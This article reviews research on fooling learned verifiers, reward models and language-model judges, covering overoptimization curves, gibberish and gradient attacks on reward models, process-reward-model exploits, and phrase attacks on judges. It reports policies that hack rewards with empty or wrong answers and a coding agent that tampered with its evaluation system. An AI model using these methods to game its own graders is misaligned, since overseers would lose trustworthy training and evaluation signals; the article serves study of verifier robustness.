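# Whether learned verifiers and reward models can be fooled by adversarial outputs

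## What a verifier is and what it means to fool one

In machine learning, a verifier is any procedure that takes a problem and a proposed output and returns a score or a verdict. Some verifiers are hand-written programs, such as a script that compares a final number with an answer key. Others, called learned verifiers, are neural networks trained on examples to tell good outputs from bad ones. Developers of large language models depend on both because training produces far more text than people can grade. For example, when Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, each run produced 128,000 answers.

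An output fools a verifier when it gets a high score despite being wrong. How much this matters depends on how the score is used, and there are three main uses. In training, an algorithm adjusts the policy (the model that writes the outputs) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n candidates without being changed, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In benchmark scoring, the verdicts are combined into the published measure of a model's capability.

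Verifiers are useful in all three. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for instance, reports that best-of-n selection with a language model as the scorer raised accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by 18.5 percentage points over the base model. But both training and selection favour outputs that score well, regardless of why they do.

### The kinds of verifier in use

| Kind | What it compares an output with | What it returns | Main uses |
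|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Human preferences between pairs of outputs, absorbed into its weights | One number | Training on open-ended requests; best-of-n |
| Process reward model | Labels for good and bad reasoning steps, absorbed into its weights | A score for each step | Guiding a search; best-of-n; sometimes training |
| Language-model judge | A reference answer, a list of criteria, or only the instructions in its prompt | A verdict or score, often with reasons | Training; best-of-n; benchmark scoring |
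| Trained verifier | Labelled right and wrong solutions, often with a reference answer as well | A probability or verdict of correctness | Best-of-n; training where fixed rules misread answers |
| Exact checker | An answer key, a test suite, or the rules of a proof language | Pass or fail | Training in mathematics and code; benchmark scoring |

A reward model starts life as a language model. Its builders attach a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an output into a single number, the reward r. The training data are pairs of outputs to the same request, where a person has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training loss from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring output i to output j depends only on the difference between their scores:

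P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the network to the recorded choices then means minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

If the network scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, it gives the human's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and with the chosen output 2 points below, it is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so a reward of 5 does not mean that an answer is correct. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) uses this point to distinguish reward models, which rank quality, from verifiers in the narrower sense, which assess correctness. The loss also covers only outputs that people compared. The network's scores for text unlike those outputs depend on how it generalises, and training can lead a policy to produce such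 text.

Trained verifiers learn from labels of right and wrong instead of preferences. One common design, the outcome reward model, predicts at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the solution will end in the correct answer. (Some researchers use the term for any network that scores a whole output.) The training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is labeled correct. A process reward model addresses this problem by training on a label for each step, typically −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. Its users then combine the step scores, for example by taking the mean or the lowest score.

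A language-model judge needs no special training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter judge that receives a question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, and must reply "YES" or "NO". For other question sets, the paper uses exact checkers: comparing strings, running Math-Verify (a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent), and running generated code against test cases.

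When there is no reference answer, the judge often uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe the usual calculation in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric has weights of 5 for advising an emergency call, 3 for asking about allergies, and −4 for giving a wrong dose. An answer that advises the call, doesn't ask about allergies, and gives a wrong dose gets a reward of (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 0.125. If the judge overlooks the wrong dose, the same answer gets 5 / 8 = 0.625.

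Developers of current models mix these kinds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, says that rule-based verifiers and test cases suffice for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the policy itself, which judges outputs using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improved both its judging and its writing. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, explains why its developers used three kinds together. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models give steady signals and train efficiently, but policies exploit their superficial patterns more easily. Judges resist this better, but their scores are noisier.

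A benchmark loses much of its value as a test when the verifier that scores it is also used in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to evaluate a model with the same family of judge that supplied its training reward. Plesner and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by training with inexpensive judges and evaluating with three stronger ones from different companies, which they call golden verifiers. They rank an oracle that always returns the true verdict above these, but describe it as unattainable for their medical, legal and financial tasks. An exact oracle is easy to write for tasks like adding decimals, which is why so much of the controlled evidence comes from such tasks.

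An exact checker can still be wrong about which answers are correct. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports tasks that no agent could solve because the reference solution and the checker shared a mistake, so the reference solution passed and every correct answer failed.

### Errors, soundness and completeness

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate as the share of correct outputs that it rejects. These rates are easy to misread on hard problems, where most outputs are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a verifier with a false positive rate of 5 percent and no false negatives accepts 45 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones, so nearly a third of what it accepts is wrong.

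Both definitions assume a true verdict, which somebody has to choose. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer cares about valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. This choice is harder in software. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) treat every test suite as a stand-in for what the user meant, which the user often cannot spell out in advance. They also count it as a false positive when a coding agent finds the official fix online and submits it, since the agent has not solved the task even if the code works.

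Errors also differ in whether they follow a pattern. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the true verdict, it is independent of the problem and the output, as when a coin flip decides whether to reverse the reward. A systematic error depends on some property of the output or the problem, such as a keyword, a format, or closeness to the right number. Only systematic errors give a policy something to learn, such as producing the keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

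Error rates are averages over some collection of outputs. Soundness is a much stronger property. It comes from the theory of interactive proofs, founded by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) defines completeness to mean that the honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability *for any prover*, including one that chooses its strategy to deceive. Applied to a model's answers, this means that no prover can get a sound verifier to accept a wrong answer, and some prover can get a complete verifier to accept every correct answer.

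Soundness requires a verifier to reject any wrong output. A learned verifier may accept only one wrong output in a thousand on a test set and still be thoroughly unsound, if someone can find the kind of output it accepts and write more of it. Completeness requires only that the verifier accept some form of each correct answer. A checker whose answer key lists "1/2" may reject "0.5", which is a false negative, but it is still complete as long as a prover can always write its answers in the form the checker expects.

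Some hand-designed protocols come with proofs of soundness. For six families of tasks, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) bounds the chance of accepting a false claim below 2^(−23), about one in eight million, whatever the prover does. Learned verifiers have no comparable guarantee, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes their soundness as "empirical rather than guaranteed". That soundness can also disappear on hard questions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another about its answer before accepting or rejecting it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, the accuracy of the verdicts fell nearly to chance because the questioning model did not know enough to catch a bad argument or recognise a good one.

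### Three adversaries

Whether a verifier can be fooled depends on who or what is looking for its mistakes. The word "adversary" is used for three quite different things.

A person who writes text to mislead a scorer sees the task, perhaps the grading instructions, and at most the scorer's verdicts. They can change only the wording of the output. One example is a job applicant who adds a line to a CV to sway the screening model. The applicant intends to deceive and understands roughly why the trick might work, but can make only a limited number of attempts.

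A search procedure with access to the scorer has far more information. It can read the score of every candidate it tries, and in some set-ups also the scorer's internal probabilities or gradients, which indicate how a small change to the text would change the score. It still changes only the text, but it can make thousands of attempts, and the result need not look like anything a person would write. Gupta and Joshi distinguish phrases that an external attacker supplies from tokens that a search finds in the judge's own output distribution. Best-of-n selection is a mild form of such a search. It isn't designed as an attack, but it also looks for the highest score, and with a large n it will find the verifier's mistakes along with the good answers.

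A policy in training has less information than either of them. It has no access to the scorer's weights and usually receives only a number for each output it produces. But training changes the policy's own weights, so an error that happens to be rewarded on one problem can spread to all of them. This can happen without any intent to fool the scorer. If outputs with a certain opening phrase score slightly better than similar outputs, training makes the phrase more common, and more outputs then collect the undeserved reward, which reinforces the phrase further. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, and that the goal the rubric was meant to capture has no separate effect.

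Policies that act as agents can use a command line and edit files, so they can see and change more than text. In a review of training runs for one of its coding models, the Qwen Team found that the agent retrieved material containing the solution in 4.32 percent of attempts. Of those attempts, 72.34 percent passed the tests, compared with 59.99 percent overall. The agent tampered with the evaluation system in 8.25 percent of attempts, but only 41.47 percent of those passed.

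A verifier's resistance to one adversary is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another. Gupta and Joshi report a process reward model that withstood gradient-based attacks but was fooled by a policy trained against it. The reverse must also be possible, because a gradient-based search may find a nonsense string that no policy would ever write, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

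### How a verdict changes the policy

Most recent work studies the drifting policy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, takes its reward from a learned reward model. RLVR originally replaced that model with a programmatic check, but many developers now use language-model judges in RLVR too.

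The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the policy writes a group of outputs: 4 in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, 8 in those of Plesner and colleagues, 32 in GLM-5's training on reasoning tasks. The verifier gives each output a reward, often just 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output,

A = (r − mean) / std

where r is the output's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. An update to the weights makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. The reward therefore counts only relative to the rest of the group, and a mistake about one output changes the advantages of all the others.

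A problem from the experiments of Egashira and colleagues shows the effect: 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. One of their deliberately flawed verifiers accepts any answer within 10 percent of the truth, which here means anything from about 71.67 to 87.60. An answer of 75 is off by 5.8 percent and passes. Now suppose the policy writes four answers, one correct, one near miss and two far off. (585.201 is what comes out if the two signs are swapped, and −33.05 is close to an answer that one of the trained models actually gave.)

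| Answer | Reward from an exact oracle | Advantage | Reward with 10% tolerance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| 75 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 585.201 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| −33.05 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

With the oracle the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the near miss receives (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58, the same as the wild guesses. With the tolerant verifier the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the near miss receives (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Training now pushes towards 75 exactly as hard as towards 79.637. (Software that divides by three instead of four in the standard deviation gives −0.5 and +0.87, which changes nothing of substance.)

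Training with the tolerant verifier still improves a policy that begins with wild guesses, because it discourages those guesses more strongly than the oracle does. But once all four answers lie within 10 percent, all four rewards are 1 and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing more from the group. The verifier reward, which is the average score from the verifier in use, is then at its maximum. The true reward, which is the average score an exact oracle would give, could have any value, even zero.

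A false negative affects the same group differently. If a strict checker rejects 79.637 over its formatting, all four rewards are 0 and the group yields no update, so the policy fails to learn from the correct answer but does not learn anything wrong.

### Four views

Researchers draw very different conclusions from this mechanism. The Qwen Team hold that a verifier only approximates what people want, that sustained optimisation widens the gap, and that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable. They apply this to unit tests as well as learned scorers.

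Others expect a learned verifier to remain reliable if it is trained against an opponent that tries to deceive it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves that, in an idealised version of this training, an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the provers respond exists if and only if the verifier can be both complete and sound.

A third group would rather replace learned scorers with exact checkers. *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks learned verifiers below executable checks because a policy can game a verifier that is itself a model. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal go further, arguing that RLVR nearly eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

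Another view is that most verifier errors do little harm. Plesner and colleagues compared a dozen judges as sources of training reward. Models trained with two inexpensive judges scored on average one to three points below those trained with the best judge tested, and grading with these two cost about one percent as much as grading with the golden verifiers.

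## The case that any learned scorer fails under enough optimisation

Developers train a learned scorer on a sample that covers almost none of the outputs it may have to judge. A preference dataset might hold 100,000 comparisons, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^500 different outputs of 100 tokens each. Some of those outputs are likely to get scores that are far too high.

A learned scorer's rare overestimates do little damage on ordinary outputs. But as an optimiser keeps searching for high scores, good outputs run out of room to improve, and overrated ones make up more of what it finds. The Qwen Team uses this reasoning to argue that no fixed reward function stays effective.

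The conclusion follows only if bad outputs with very high scores exist and the optimiser can reach them in the search it actually performs. A large output space does not guarantee either condition.

### Searching longer and doing worse

OpenAI researchers made an early measurement in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They collected 8,500 school-level maths problems, now a standard benchmark called GSM8K. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a separate network, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time the system wrote 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

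Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. When they let the smaller system choose from more solutions, its accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. Nobody designed those solutions; the system only drew more samples from the same model and kept the one the verifier scored highest.

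A majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions helped. With 100 samples, it worked best to count only the top three to five solutions, and with 3,200, about the top 30. Presumably, solutions that fool the verifier reach different wrong answers, so they rarely outvote the correct one. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a verifier much smaller than the model it judged still worked remarkably well, which they took as a sign that it often relied on fairly coarse heuristics.

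### How far a policy can move before it gets worse

Unlike school mathematics problems, open-ended requests have no answer key, and paying people to rate outputs at every stage of an optimisation is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

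They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the optimised policy from the initial one. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and R as the gain in gold score over the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

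best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both curves, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the gain falls below zero, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation, even though its proxy score may still be rising.

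If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147. The whole gain is lost only at d = 4, where n is about 24 million. Best-of-n is hard to overdo because its distance grows so slowly with n. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. It also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so the same distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

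Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the decline and reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also derived that replacing the reward model with a freshly trained one k times during optimisation would raise the final score by β d ln k, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up.

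*Why the gold score falls*

Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. For outputs selected by proxy score, the expected gold score then rises in proportion to it, by the factor

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement on average, so this noise alone never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in gold score to the policy producing outputs outside the range the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it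 helps.

In one of their examples, the request is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy is small, with 12 million parameters. With n = 10, best-of-n returns the right answer, a sponge, which has a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it returns an answer about a tornado, which has a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it returns a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

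The gold model is thus a learned scorer that makes mistakes. The curves describe how one reward model diverges from another of the same family, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. The decline does not seem to require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for the truth, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted those methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

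### The ceiling on selection

When outputs are either right or wrong, the verifier's error rates limit the accuracy that selection can achieve. Suppose 5 percent of a model's outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 2 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones. A system that resamples until the verifier accepts an output is therefore right 45 times out of 64, or about 70 percent of the time. It needs about 16 draws on average, but a longer search doesn't help, because every accepted output has the same 70 percent chance of being correct.

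*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws a fixed number of samples, N, submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, and fails if it accepts none. With the numbers above, the system's success rate is 0.703 × (1 − 0.936^N), since the verifier rejects 93.6 percent of all outputs. If the verifier accepted the same correct outputs and no wrong ones, the rate would be 1 − 0.955^N.

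| Samples N | Success with 2% false positives | Success with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 34.0% | 36.9% |
| 50 | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 99.0% |

The false positives cause a loss of about three percentage points at ten samples, which a developer might reasonably ignore, but they account for nearly all the failures at a hundred.

The ceiling also falls as problems get harder. If only 0.5 percent of outputs are correct, the same verifier gives a ceiling of 18 percent. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of varying strength write many programs for each task. They used the original unit tests of two benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test suites to judge whether the programs were correct. The pattern was even less favourable: among programs that passed the original tests, those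 by weaker models failed the larger suites more often. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited resampling.

Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that the verifier let through. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when making attempts carried no penalty of its own. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be a false positive. For a weak model and a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic and human marking and finds a gap at every number of samples.

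These results support a weaker conclusion than the one in this section's title. In the worked example, selection raises accuracy from 5 to 70 percent, where it levels off rather than collapsing. The ceiling is also not specific to learned scorers, because Stroebl and colleagues used hand-written tests as verifiers.

### The highest scores decide

If a verifier returns a score, its user can raise the threshold for acceptance, which seems to offer a way past the ceiling. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out when this succeeds. They used the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted as the threshold moves. Raising the threshold moves the verifier from the top right of the curve towards the bottom left.

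For a single question, they prove that rejection sampling (drawing until an output passes the threshold) and best-of-n approach the same accuracy as the search grows:

limit = s π / (s π + 1 − π)

Here π is the share of correct outputs before selection, and s is the slope of the curve at its strict end. Roughly, s is how many times likelier a correct output is than a wrong one to get a top score. With π at 5 percent, a slope of 45 makes 70 percent of the selected outputs correct, as in the earlier example. A slope of 10 makes 34 percent correct, and a slope of 1 leaves the share at 5 percent, so the search achieves nothing. To reach 99 percent, a correct output would have to be 1,881 times likelier than a wrong one to get a top score.

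The one exception is when some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, in which case the limit is 100 percent. The mathematics therefore does not prove that every learned scorer fails. The outcome depends on how the scorer performs at false positive rates near zero, which an ordinary test set hardly measures. A test set with 1,000 wrong outputs cannot distinguish a false positive rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

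Dorner and colleagues also show that best-of-n accuracy on a question can fall as n grows only if the scorer's ROC curve is not concave. This happens when wrong outputs are more common, relative to correct ones, in some band of scores than in a lower band. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues measured implies that their verifier had such a band on at least some problems.

Small trials cannot show where accuracy will end up as the number of samples grows. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n results up to any given n are compatible with a final accuracy of either zero or 100 percent. In an experiment on GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when the system drew few samples and differed only when it drew more.

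The impossibility proof covers every scorer that could exist, so it doesn't rule out accurate predictions about particular kinds of scorer. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, for one family of reward models and averaged over many requests. Such predictions are useful for as long as the family behaves as before. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the scorer actively.

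The limit may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider a pass-or-fail reward with a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the initial policy. They prove that the best policy under this reward approaches the result of rejection sampling as the penalty shrinks to zero. A real training run can do worse, because a wrong output that passes gets the same reward as a right one, and without the penalty nothing keeps the policy at its original mix of the two.

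### Searching for high-scoring nonsense

A search that edits text directly can move much further from the scorer's training data than best-of-n, which draws its candidates from a model that writes fluent text. A gradient-guided search starts with arbitrary tokens, which the scorer represents as vectors of numbers. At each position, it uses the gradient of the score with respect to these vectors to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score most. Because the estimate is rough, it runs the most promising replacements through the scorer, keeps the highest-scoring one whether or not the text makes sense, and repeats.

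For very short outputs, a search can try every possibility. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer, and the models overvalued common tokens. Models that had learned similar preferences thus disagreed widely on outputs unlike their training data, as would be expected if accidents of training determine the scores of such outputs.

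In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked reward models with longer outputs and without using their gradients. They trained an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its only feedback. A fixed table swapped each of the attacker's tokens for another before the text reached the reward model, so the attacker could write normally while the reward model received nonsense. They built one version of the table by decoding the attacker's token numbers with another model's vocabulary, and the other by shuffling the vocabulary at random.

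The targets were two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. After training on 10,000 real user requests, the attacker generated eight outputs for each of 100 new requests. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of these outputs with the scores of GPT-5's answers to the same requests.

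| Reward model | Output | Mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama version | GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| | Attack, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| | Attack, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |
| Qwen version | GPT-5 answers | +8.12 | – |
| | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| | Attack, other model's vocabulary | +16.86 | 97.9% |
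| | Attack, shuffled vocabulary | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The successful outputs were repeated fragments of several languages and of computer code. Random tokens scored low, which shows that these reward models do penalise most nonsense. They overrate only particular patterns, which the attacker had to learn. With the shuffled vocabulary and the Llama version, the mean score before training was −18.15, and barely one output in a hundred beat GPT-5's answer. Cutting an output short can also remove much of its score. In the other attack on the Llama version, outputs cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about +7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above +30.

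Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of the two reward models and tested it only on that model. Both models have the weakness, but it is not yet known whether a string that fools one would also fool the other. If the same string fooled several reward models, averaging their scores would give developers less protection.

### Process reward models

Judging a solution step by step gives a process reward model's errors more chances to accumulate, even though it might seem to make the model harder to fool. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in such a model can grow into complete failure when a search relies on it throughout the generation of a solution.

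*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models in three ways, with more optimisation each time. The models were Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the reward is the score after the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so its reward is the lowest step score.

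*Edits to style and logic*

The first test involved no optimisation. GPT-4o edited existing solutions, or the questions attached to them, in eight ways. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning intact and should not have changed the reward. The other four damaged the logic, or its fit with the question, and should have lowered the reward sharply. The table gives the average change for the two larger models, whose rewards run from 0 to 1.

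| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adding words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cutting words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Attaching a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models ignored style, as they should, but responded unevenly to bad logic. Qwen lowered the reward by only 0.32, and Skywork by 0.20, when the solution was for an entirely different question. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises the swapped question and that Qwen largely misses it, which is hard to reconcile with their own averages. Either way, neither model catches every kind of corruption. Their conclusion that the models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning is too strong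 for Qwen, which took off most of the reward when the numbers no longer matched.

*Gradient attacks*

For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition. They used gradients to find a sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward of all eight, then added the same sequence to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition.

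The smallest model's average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on the solutions used in the search and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the new ones. The effective sequences consisted mostly of connecting words and formatting. The larger Skywork model's reward rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 at best. The attack failed on Qwen, whose reward fell from 0.66 to 0.44 on the original solutions and slightly on the new ones. Tiwari and colleagues think that taking the lowest step score protects the model, because tokens that raise one step's score tend to lower another's. Each set had only eight solutions, so the small differences mean little, but the contrast between the smallest model's rise to 0.92 and Qwen's lack of any gain is clear.

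*Training against the scorer*

In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the process reward model supplying the reward. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent. With the small Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 percent. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero.

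The two policies learned different ways to score highly. With Qwen, the policy wrote one sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stopped. That sentence made no mathematical claim, so it contained no mistakes and its lowest step score was perfect. With Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what Skywork was rewarding by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so 43 percent of the gain came from wording alone. The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but it can hardly represent much better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems was near zero.

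Measuring a scorer's sensitivity to style on ordinary text cannot rule out that it overrates a particular style that is rare in that text. In the first test, rephrasing ordinary solutions had almost no effect on the larger Skywork model, which suggested that style did not matter. But style was worth 0.169 on text that a policy had optimised against the smaller model. Part of the difference may come from the size of the model.

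### Would training find such outputs?

Defenders of learned scorers reasonably reply that the nonsense strings found by gradient attacks do fool the scorer but are irrelevant, because training cannot reinforce a string that the policy never writes. A policy starts out writing fluent text, and many developers use a KL penalty to keep it close to that text.

The gibberish study only partly addresses this. Its attacker was a language model trained with standard GRPO at a small learning rate, so finding high-scoring nonsense does not require gradients through the scorer. But the replacement table turned the attacker's text into nonsense from the start, and Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty. They showed that training can get from low-scoring nonsense to high-scoring nonsense. An ordinary policy starts from fluent text, so to reach high-scoring nonsense it would first have to pass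 through outputs that these reward models score badly.

Tiwari and colleagues, by contrast, treat their gradient attacks as a worst case and base their argument on the training runs, in which the policy received only scores and produced readable text. The Qwen reward model withstood the gradient search, but within 100 steps of policy training it gave a perfect reward to an empty announcement. A policy can therefore exploit a reward model with ordinary sentences, without finding strange strings.

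The KL penalty is also a weaker defence than it looks. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

The training runs are also limited by their policy, a small model that could solve almost none of the AIME problems. Training had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce, so the reward could rise only if the outputs looked better without being correct. A stronger policy could also get the maximum score from the Qwen reward model with an empty announcement, but it would sample correct solutions that score nearly as well, and training might settle on those instead.

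## How language-model judges are led to accept empty or wrong answers

Language-model judges have accepted outputs that contain no answer at all, even when the correct answer was in the judge's prompt. Policies have found such outputs on their own during training. Judges that are given the correct answer, as they often are, should be harder to fool than reward models, because they only have to compare the output with that answer, while a reward model has to estimate quality from the output alone.

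### Early attacks

The first attacks targeted judges that had no reference answer. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed. Using a small model, FlanT5-xl, as the judge, they built the phrase one word at a time, trying every word in an English word list and keeping the one that raised the average score most. Four words raised the model's average score for summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and its average for dialogue replies from 2.93 to 4.63. Some phrases also raised the scores given by Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, which were not used in the search. Strings found with gradients seem to transfer less well. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes suffixes of this kind that failed on every model except the one used to find them.

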